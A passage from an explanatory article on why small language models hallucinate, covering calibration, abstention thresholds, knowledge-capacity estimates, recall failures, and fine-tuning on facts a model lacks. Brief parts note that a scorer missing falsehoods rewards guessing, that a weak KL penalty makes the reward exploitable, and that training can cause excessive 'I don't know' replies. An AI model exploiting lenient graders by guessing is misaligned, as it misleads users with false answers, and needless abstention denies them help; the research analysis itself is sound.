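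Evidence from finished chat models is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and finished versions of models on multiple-choice knowledge questions. From base to finished version, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 4 to 24 percentage points for Qwen3 4B, from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B and from 7 to 17 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though all three became more accurate. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

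*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found worse calibration in five of eight finished models and better calibration in three. The calibration gap shrank from 17 to 7 points for Qwen2.5 7B. It also shrank for Llama 3.1 8B, for which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite. The models sorted user requests by intent, which needs few stored facts, so these results are weaker evidence about hallucination. Neither study separates the effects of SFT from those of later training.

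Long answers also require the model to stop when it runs out of facts. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) tested whether models that had learned a set of diary entries could recall exactly the right number. Models that were too small often stopped early or invented extra entries. The size needed to succeed depended on the architecture and the amount of training data.

The argument doesn't require a model to introspect in any deep sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case in which separate circuits in a model distinguish things it knows about from things it doesn't, and suggests that a model could use such circuits to answer questions about its own knowledge without examining its own states. Such a signal would be enough to decide when to abstain. Models of around 4 billion parameters and up seem to have a usable but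 unreliable one, and the evidence for models near 1 billion conflicts.

### A scorer that misses falsehoods

The threshold also assumes that the scorer recognizes every wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts a share f of the wrong answers as correct. Writing T for the original threshold c/(1+c), the new one works out to

$$\frac{T - f}{1 - f}$$

With a penalty of c = 1 and a perfect scorer, the model should answer when its chance of being correct exceeds one half. If the scorer misses a quarter of the falsehoods, the threshold drops to one third. If it misses half, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess, as it would with no penalty. With c = 3, the threshold reaches zero only when the scorer misses three quarters of the falsehoods.

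Schulman acknowledged that human labelers may lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF as OpenAI then practiced it depended on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Mitchell likewise writes in a Stanford dissertation that annotators will often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one.

Schulman saw a further problem in the ranking data, which give the reward model no effective signal about how much better or more correct one answer is than another. Because the threshold depends on the size of that difference, the reward has no usable value of c if the labelers do not place a wrong answer clearly below "I don't know".

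Goldberg proposed using a second model instead of human labelers to score answers. Developers could keep the human-written answers from the SFT data, let the model write its own, and have the second model check whether the two mean the same thing. The second model needs no knowledge of the subject because it only compares the two texts. For short factual questions, this is a more promising way to score answers than relying on a person's memory, and later methods use similar factual rewards. However, it only works for questions that come with a trusted answer, and a paragraph-length biography can contain true statements that the reference leaves out.

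### Something to reinforce

If the model never writes "I don't know" during training, that reply can never be rewarded. Suppose the model abstains once in a thousand answers and training samples eight answers per question. On more than 99% of questions, all eight will be attempts to answer. Training can lower the probability of the wrong ones, but most of that probability may move to other guesses.

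Goldberg concedes this difficulty. He suggests starting with some SFT on examples that say "I don't know" and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Schulman divided the work in the same way. Example answers can show a model how to express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit an error, and the reward then teaches it when to do so. In its strongest form, the view therefore holds that SFT can help as well as harm, because reinforcement learning depends on behavior that SFT introduces.

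*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that small models can be taught to abstain well. Fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters sometimes did better on abstention tests than base models with 70 billion. But the tendency to pick one of the offered answers may be hard to remove. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one choice in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", even their 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and showing it up to 20 worked examples didn't help.

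Training can also make a model say "I don't know" too often. Goldberg worried that this could happen whether the model learned from examples or from rewards, and he called it an open research question. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also warns that rewarding refusals too generously can have this effect. Gao's post points out that the KL term in the usual RLHF objective penalizes a useful change in when the model abstains as much as any other change of the same size. A strong KL penalty could therefore preserve the guessing learned in SFT, while a weak one leaves the reward easier to exploit.

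## The view that small models hallucinate because they know less

A small model can store fewer facts than a large one, so more of what people ask should fall outside its parametric knowledge. Training with a reward can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but does not supply the fact. If missing knowledge is the main cause of hallucination in small models, Alpaca made more errors than text-davinci-003 mainly because it was smaller.

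### How much a model can store

To measure capacity, researchers need training text whose information content they can calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated such text about invented people. A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and put them into ordinary English sentences. Because the values are random, a model has to memorize them.

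Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored knowledge in bits, where picking one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. They used a trained model's predictions to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. GPT-2-style models of various sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

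These results allow a rough estimate for a model with 1 billion parameters. Each invented person takes up the following space:

| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

That makes about 48 bits, and recording which names are in use adds roughly 2 more. At 2 bits per parameter the model has 2 billion bits, so the number of people it can hold is

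$$N \approx \frac{2 \times 10^9}{50} = 4 \times 10^7$$

The estimate that the model can store five facts about each of 40 million people, or 200 million facts in total, assumes that it stores nothing else and that each fact appears 1,000 times in training. If each fact appears only 100 times, the estimate drops to about 20 million people.

Irrelevant training text lowers a model's capacity for facts much further. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of "junk" for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. The billion-parameter model would then hold facts about roughly a million people. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So models of the same size can hold very different numbers of facts, depending on how developers prepare the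 training text.

Compression also matters, because people often round a small model's parameters to fit it on a laptop. In these experiments, rounding to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, about a third of the original. Other rounding methods may reduce it less.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies and measured memorization by compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a sequence the model gives probability p. If a random sequence takes 1,000 bits to write down without the model and 200 with it, the model has memorized 800 bits. The researchers enlarged the training set until the total memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

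That is nearly twice Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for much smaller transformers that learned random labels. The number of bits per parameter depends on what the model has to memorize and how one counts it. But all three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the argument about size depends on little more than that.

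Even at the highest figure, a model could memorize only a tiny fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, around one part in 2,000. This doesn't mean the model loses 99.95% of the facts, because much of the text is repetitive or contains no facts worth keeping.

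Estimates of how large a model would need to be to memorize broad factual knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li think that 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size could store more than 100 times the information that Allen-Zhu and Li allow for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Neither estimate was measured on a real chat model, and relying on either would be unwise.

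### Rare facts and repeated training

Some facts appear far more often than others in real text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that language models are less accurate on the rare ones. ChatGPT's low scores on FActScore biographies of obscure people fit this pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have usually taken the pattern as a sign of limited capacity.

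The experiments with invented people suggest why small models would have particular trouble with rare facts. A model stores 2 bits of information per parameter when it sees each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times. The same amount of information therefore takes twice as many parameters to store when the facts are rarer, and a small model has fewer parameters to store it in.

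This is hard to test on ordinary chat models because nobody knows exactly which facts their training text contained. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each entry had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. The models ranged from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings, so all were small by today's standards.

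To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and let it complete the object. They counted the completion as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair. Every hallucination on an entry from the training set was therefore about something the model had seen.

With the data fixed, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and models needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest hallucination rate. Developers normally train on most text only once or a few times and rely on different documents repeating the same fact. For a model of a given size and training length, adding more data increased hallucination because there was more to memorize. With ordinary text, by contrast, more data usually improves a model's predictions.

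The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of the training facts wrong. Limited capacity can't easily explain these errors. The smallest dataset had roughly 6.5 million facts, so at 2 bits per parameter, the largest model had about 500 bits per fact. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies takes 16 bits. The smallest model had only about 1 bit per fact, so it couldn't have stored them all.

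Part of the remaining 5% came from sampling. When Hron and colleagues made the model always choose the most probable token instead, its hallucination rate fell to about 1.5%. Sampling can occasionally produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one the highest probability.

Every model, whatever its size, hallucinated at least 50% of the time on facts outside the training set, since a person's birth date can't be inferred from other people's. Training for 20 or more passes over the data also tended to make these errors more common, so developers can't simply repeat the text until the model has memorized it.

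Reducing the hallucination rate on training facts to 5% took a model about ten times larger than the usual rule for spending a computing budget recommends. Developers of small models instead choose a model smaller than the rule recommends so that it is cheap to run, and this evidence suggests that it memorizes fewer facts as a result. However, the smaller the model, the easier its remaining hallucinations were for a trained detector to pick out.

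These experiments give more direct support for the view that size matters than comparisons of finished chat models do, because only the size, the training length or the data changed. But the models had no instruction training and had to complete every entry, whereas a chat model can decline to answer.

### Accuracy and abstention in current models

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy on AA-Omniscience separately from the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in early 2026, show why both measures are necessary. All four models below wrote out intermediate reasoning before they answered.

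| Qwen3.5 model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13 | 70 | 17 | 80% |
| 9B | 15 | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| 27B | 21 | 63 | 16 | about 80% |
| 397B | 30 | 62 | 8 | 88% |

The first two rows are based on Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), and the last is based on its *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026). The 27B model's accuracy comes from the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, and its index of −42 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers.

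A hundredfold increase in size raised the number of right answers from 13 to 30 but lowered the number of wrong ones only from 70 to 62. The largest model answered more questions correctly and abstained about half as often, so it had the highest hallucination rate of the four. Someone who judged the family by that rate alone would conclude that small models hallucinate less.

The 397B model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, but its total parameter count is probably the better guide to how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with the same kind of design that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and an ordinary model with the same total could store only 1.3 times as much.

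Accuracy rises with size in Google's older Gemma 3 family too, from 1% at 270 million parameters to 4% at 1 billion, 8% at 4 billion and 12% at 27 billion. Yet Qwen3.5 4B gets as many questions right as Gemma 3 27B. Its intermediate reasoning may explain some of that, but probably not most, because reasoning raised the accuracy of the previous 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by only about 2 points. Differences in training text and method must account for much of the rest. Size therefore predicts knowledge well within a family but much less well across families.

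Two models with about the same amount of knowledge can also differ sharply in how often they guess. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on people, places and other entities from a knowledge graph, a database like the one Hron and colleagues used. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a correct description in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. The two models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

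The same thing happens among the largest models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the early-2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues with 56% right, but its index of 16 implies that it answered 40% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 90%, higher than that of Qwen3.5 4B. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 55%, but an index of 33, so it answered only 22% wrong and its hallucination rate was about 50%. Google had made the model abstain far more often while losing hardly any correct answers. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 of the benchmark, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis.

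In some families, the small models score higher on the index than the large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) reports −20 for the 8-billion-parameter E4B and −45 for the 31-billion-parameter version. A model that answered every question would need to get 40% right to score −20. No model of about 8 billion parameters came close to 40% on the leaderboard at the time, so E4B must have abstained on a large share of the questions.

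This was more pronounced in small open models released later in 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 8% and a hallucination rate of 22% for MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5 9B had an accuracy of 16% and an index of −53, which implies a hallucination rate of about 82%. MiniCPM5-2B answered half as many questions correctly but had a much better index, −12.

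MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions, though, and got about 28% of those right. Abstaining reduced the number of false answers, but when the model does answer questions this hard, users should still expect it to be wrong more than two times out of three.

MiniCPM5-1B almost never guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its index as −1, compared with −70 to −89 for models under 2 billion parameters that usually guess. With a hallucination rate of 1%, an index of −1 means that the model gives almost no correct answers either, so it is nearly useless on these questions.

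In a December 2026 article, Artificial Analysis gave OpenBMB's 15-billion-parameter model a net score of −2 on the new question set and called knowledge a relative strength. But a score so close to zero may reflect abstention more than knowledge.

Qwen3.8 27B's score of −6 in the same article is more informative. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on the old questions, and most models score lower on the new ones, according to Artificial Analysis. The score therefore improved without an increase in model size. If accuracy stayed at 21%, wrong answers must have fallen from 63 to about 27 in 100. More knowledge may have contributed, but a model that answered every question would need 47% accuracy to score −6.

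A lack of knowledge limits how many questions a small model can answer correctly, but its developers have a good deal of control over whether it guesses or abstains on the rest. The view that size comes first explains the low accuracy well, but not why one model with 8% accuracy guesses and another abstains.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

A model can also give a wrong answer because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the Boardwalk club, where the band Oasis played its first gig. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when asked which band played its first gig there.

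The researchers built a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The passages averaged 116 words. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were correct.

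Calderon and colleagues used a harder test to decide whether a model knew a fact. Without the passage, the model had to answer four questions, two in each direction, and get more than half of its replies to each question right. They ran each question eight times on 13 models, with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer.

Recall is the main bottleneck for the strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Thinking cut the failures to 11–12%.

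Very small models get facts wrong mainly because they haven't stored them. Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B. Since a model can fail to recall only what it has stored, recall failures could affect at most 15% of the facts for the 1B model. As the Gemma models grew, a larger share of their errors came from recall, which failed on up to 40% of facts without thinking and 33% with it.

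The same shift appears with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 85% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63% of those from rarely visited ones, so its trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them. Gemma 3 4B had a much larger storage gap between popular and rare facts, so the older explanation, that models lack room for rare facts, still fits small models fairly well.

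Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model passes either of two tests with a long hint, but count it as known only if the model answers all four unaided questions correctly. A model that always answers the direct question but always fails the reverse one therefore counts as not knowing the fact, even though people may never ask the reverse question. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

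The storage test can also miss facts. In models built for thinking, the use of thinking produced correct answers for 5–20% of the facts that had seemed absent and that the models had failed to recall directly, though some of these answers may have been inferences or good guesses. A model can also lack a fact even when it has room to store it. Gemma 3 1B could in principle hold tens of millions of invented biographies, yet it lacked most of a sample of facts from Wikipedia. Its training text may have repeated those facts too rarely or mixed them with too much other material. More parameters help in either case, but better-prepared text might help too.

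Calderon and colleagues suggest that post-training can improve recall of facts a model has already stored, whereas missing facts call for a larger model or more training data. Post-training can help a model with 27 billion parameters recall many facts, but a model with one billion has few stored, and the best it can learn to do is abstain when asked about the rest.

Thinking should also help small models less, because it mainly recovers facts already stored. On the early-2026 AA-Omniscience leaderboard, it raised accuracy from 10% to 13% for Qwen3 4B, from 16% to 21% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 24% to 31% for Qwen3.5 397B. The gain in percentage points grew with size, as expected. But relative to each model's starting accuracy, the gains were fairly similar, between a quarter and a third, so this is only weak support for the view.

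### Supplying the facts

If small models hallucinate because they lack facts, a document containing those facts should help them more than it helps large models. Some older results on summaries fit this prediction. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reports a hallucination rate of 2.8% on Vectara's leaderboard for the company's 7-billion-parameter Neural Chat, compared with 3% for GPT-4, a far larger model.

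A difference of 0.2 points means little, and Intel was promoting its own model, but the bigger model's usual large advantage had disappeared. However, Neural Chat had been trained with DPO, so its result can't show how well a small model does with SFT alone.

Results on harder document tasks are more mixed. MiniCPM5-2B scored 59% on a test by Artificial Analysis in which models must find and combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, but it answered only 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. This gap shows that a model can know very little and still read reasonably well, though it doesn't measure the benefit of having a document, because the two tests use different questions.

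GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents and sets detailed requirements for the answers. MiniCPM5-2B passed 1% of the tasks outright, and the larger gpt-oss-20b passed 2%. The failures include incomplete work as well as false statements, but they show that having the right document is far from enough for a demanding task.

With search, the model or the system around it must first find the right page. In the FActScore biographies, Perplexity AI, which searches the web, scored higher than ChatGPT, but more than a quarter of its claims still had no support in Wikipedia.

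*HalluHard* tests models in long conversations and requires them to provide citations. It reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate only by about half, and that GPT-5.2 with thinking stayed near 30% even when it could search. Both are large models, so small size is unlikely to explain the hallucinations that remained.

The drop suggests that missing facts caused a large part of the errors. The others may occur because the search misses the relevant page, or because the model finds the page but attributes to it something it doesn't contain. An error in an early reply can also carry over into later ones.

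A small model with search faces all of these problems. Search also helps only if it is run. If the model decides when to search and is confident in a made-up birthplace, it may never look it up.

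## The view that fine-tuning answers ask for facts the model lacks

Because a small model stores fewer facts than a large one, the same example answers contain more facts that it lacks. Schulman and Goldberg warned in 2023 that training a model on facts it lacks teaches it to guess, and they recommended reinforcement learning. But if the content of the examples causes the guessing, changing the examples might remove it without a later training stage.

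Ordinary fine-tuning data contain many facts that the model lacks. Becker and colleagues took 3,467 answers that people had written for a public chat dataset and used a larger model to split them into claims. They then quizzed the base version of Qwen3 4B on the nearly 40,000 claims that required stored knowledge. It failed to consistently recall 21% of them, or more than two claims per answer. One of these claims was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The model was asked about it ten times and always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. OLMo 3 7B failed on 19% of the claims. The true shares are probably a little lower, because the models missed some claims only because the quiz questions were poorly worded.

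### ChatGPT's style without its facts

Two months after Alpaca, in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gave an early warning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public Discord servers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

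The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. ChatGPT got 31% right. The LLaMA models did as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

The broad mix changed the style of the answers far more than their accuracy. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98–99% of the fine-tuned copies' answers. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy 81%. One copy explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

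Gudibande and colleagues cited Schulman and Goldberg's warning and suggested that developers might want to avoid imitating better models, but their experiment didn't test it. They attributed the lower scores to the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Natural Questions also counts only exact matches, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right name.

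The last row of the table does not fit the view well. ChatGPT's short answers probably included many facts that LLaMA 7B lacked, but accuracy rose by 5 points. One possible reason is that the researchers trained on the data only once, which may be too little for a model to learn unknown facts.

### Unknown facts are slow to learn

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how long it takes. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from the middle of Google's range whose parameter count Google has not published, and short questions generated from Wikidata. First they had to find out which answers the model already knew. They put each question to it in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token, plus 16 randomly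 sampled answers. That made 170 answers per question, which they sorted into four categories:

| Category | Which answers were correct | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten "most probable" answers | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of those ten | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the ten, but at least one sample | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
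| Unknown | None of the 170 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The last category seems sound. Even after long fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown ones. No person, place or answer in the test questions appeared in the training set, so a model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It also had to answer every question, so any drop in correct answers was an equal rise in false ones.

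The model's accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples left accuracy up to that point almost unchanged. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and the more unknown examples it had learned, the worse it did on new questions. The drop in accuracy reached 14 points, and it reached 6 points on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training data, such as who founded a company.

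Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a regression:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{known}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unknown}}{N}$$

N is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. Measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone can't explain the drop, because models that trained just as long on known examples lost very little.

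Restricting the data to the easiest facts wasn't the best choice either. A model trained only on highly known facts peaked at 40.5% accuracy, while one trained on "maybe known" facts reached 43.6%. With unknown facts alone, the peak was 37.5% and the final accuracy 25.8%. Much of that final loss in accuracy was on facts the base model had known well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reinterprets the whole effect as forgetting.

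Developers of ordinary chat models usually go through their SFT data a few times, not 50. If unknown facts do no harm until the model has memorized them, they can't account for many of the errors in a lightly trained model like Alpaca.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, found harm earlier in training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either known or unknown facts from the same collection of questions. Even when they stopped training early, the model trained on known facts scored 40.3% and the one trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%. After full training, the scores were 38.5% and 24.8%.

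But this large gap shrank when the models were tested in other ways. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the early-stopped models differed by only one point, 67.1% against 66.1%. When Gong and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the scores on the original questions rose to 43.5% and 41.6%, so the model that had learned unknown facts still had most of its older knowledge but failed to use it when given a question without examples. In biographies, which are closer to what chat users ask for, the FActScores were 58.3% and 55.5%. Training to the end lowered both by almost 9 points, about three times the difference made by the choice of facts.

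### Changing the label to "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know". At peak accuracy, the original model got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The relabeled version got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and abstained on 41. It made 35 fewer errors and gave 7 fewer correct answers, with no preference stage. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes.

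This result supports the view better than the regression does, because the benefit appeared early in training. But the benefit came from adding abstentions. Deleting the unknown questions made almost no difference at the same point, presumably because a model trained without abstentions has no alternative to guessing.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution of answers that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

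$$P_{unf} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here s_i is the label of example i, or its reward function in reinforcement learning. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has an average loss of 1.39 on these questions. If it splits its probability evenly between B and C, the loss drops to 0.69, although it has learned nothing about any individual question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would make the same guess on new unfamiliar questions.

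They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning one model on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second's moved toward 50% for B and 50% for C.

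A second experiment used open trivia questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than half were wrong. They then prepared three versions of the training data:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
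- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The results with random labels confirm part of Gao's 2021 argument, that abstentions in the training data don't help if the model can't connect them with its own lack of knowledge. The second version shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can make that connection when the labels match what it knows. Both versions had the same number of abstentions, so the difference in results came from their placement.

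Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, which was the right choice because a guess never scored lower than an abstention. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained. In both SFT and reinforcement learning, the model's behavior on unfamiliar questions depended on the target responses or rewards that developers had assigned to unfamiliar training examples.

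The comparison is slightly uneven because the reinforcement learning started from models already trained with SFT to abstain on a large share of questions. All the models also learned a single task. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, many real questions are partly familiar, and the blind guess describes only cases where a model knows nothing relevant. A chat model asked about a minor politician may know the country and the party but not the birth date.

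Developers have started to act on this research. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept the instruction data for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. This may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B abstained so much more often than Gemma 2 9B in *KGHaluBench*. But Meta also used preference training on Llama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of preference training.

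### Labels from a larger model

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, used LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B to test Schulman's prediction that a small model hallucinates more when it learns from a larger one. They had each base model answer the same trivia questions. They kept the right answers as labels and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". Then they fine-tuned the 7B model separately on each model's labels and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

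| Passes through the data | Own labels: right | Own labels: wrong | 13B labels: right | 13B labels: wrong | Wrong share of attempts (own / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,205 | 675 | 8,390 | 1,168 | 9% / 12% |
| 2 | 7,019 | 1,072 | 7,904 | 1,546 | 13% / 16% |
| 3 | 7,362 | 704 | 7,495 | 1,459 | 9% / 16% |
| 4 | 7,016 | 643 | 7,887 | 2,150 | 8% / 21% |
| 5 | 6,614 | 426 | 7,475 | 1,134 | 6% / 13% |

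The 13B labels led to more wrong answers after every pass. The increase varied erratically, from 44% after the second pass to 234% after the fourth, so the figure for any one pass deserves little weight.

After five passes, the model with 13B labels gave 861 more correct answers than the model with its own labels, but also 708 more wrong ones, and it abstained 1,569 fewer times. About 45% of the extra attempts were wrong, compared with 6% of the attempts by the model with its own labels. If an error counts against a model as much as a correct answer counts for it, the 13B labels are still slightly better after five passes, but not after three or four.

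Wee and Baghdadi overstate the result when they say it confirms the hypothesis. They note that the 13B model knew more, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" labels. The small model may just have learned to abstain less often, whatever the question. Kang's results with random labels show that a model can learn a general rate of abstaining.

The two explanations are hard to separate in this design, because a label usually changes from "I don't know" to an answer when the larger model knows something the smaller one doesn't. A better test would keep the number of abstentions fixed. Still, both versions of LLaMA 7B were trained with SFT alone, and both were wrong on a fairly small share of the questions they attempted. The model trained with its own labels achieved this low error rate while abstaining on 60% of the questions after five passes.

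### Changing only the facts

Becker and colleagues ran a test of this kind in August 2026, on the base version of Qwen3 4B. They made three training sets from the human-written answers described above, in which they had marked each factual claim as known or unknown to the model. The sets shared the same prompts, and each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The answers in the first set kept only known factual claims, those in the second kept equal numbers of known and unknown ones, and those in the third kept only unknown ones. Claims that needed no stored knowledge stayed in all three.

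The researchers then tested each model on their 500 biography prompts and 500 WildHalu prompts. The supported share excludes refusals, and the numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from that share.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals on biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | Refusals on WildHalu | Supported share on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
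| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

Raising the share of known claims in the fine-tuning answers from 50% to 100% removed about 4,000 unsupported claims from the biographies, along with 1,600 supported ones. All three sets had 302 refusal examples, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that unknown facts in ordinary chat data make a small model guess more.

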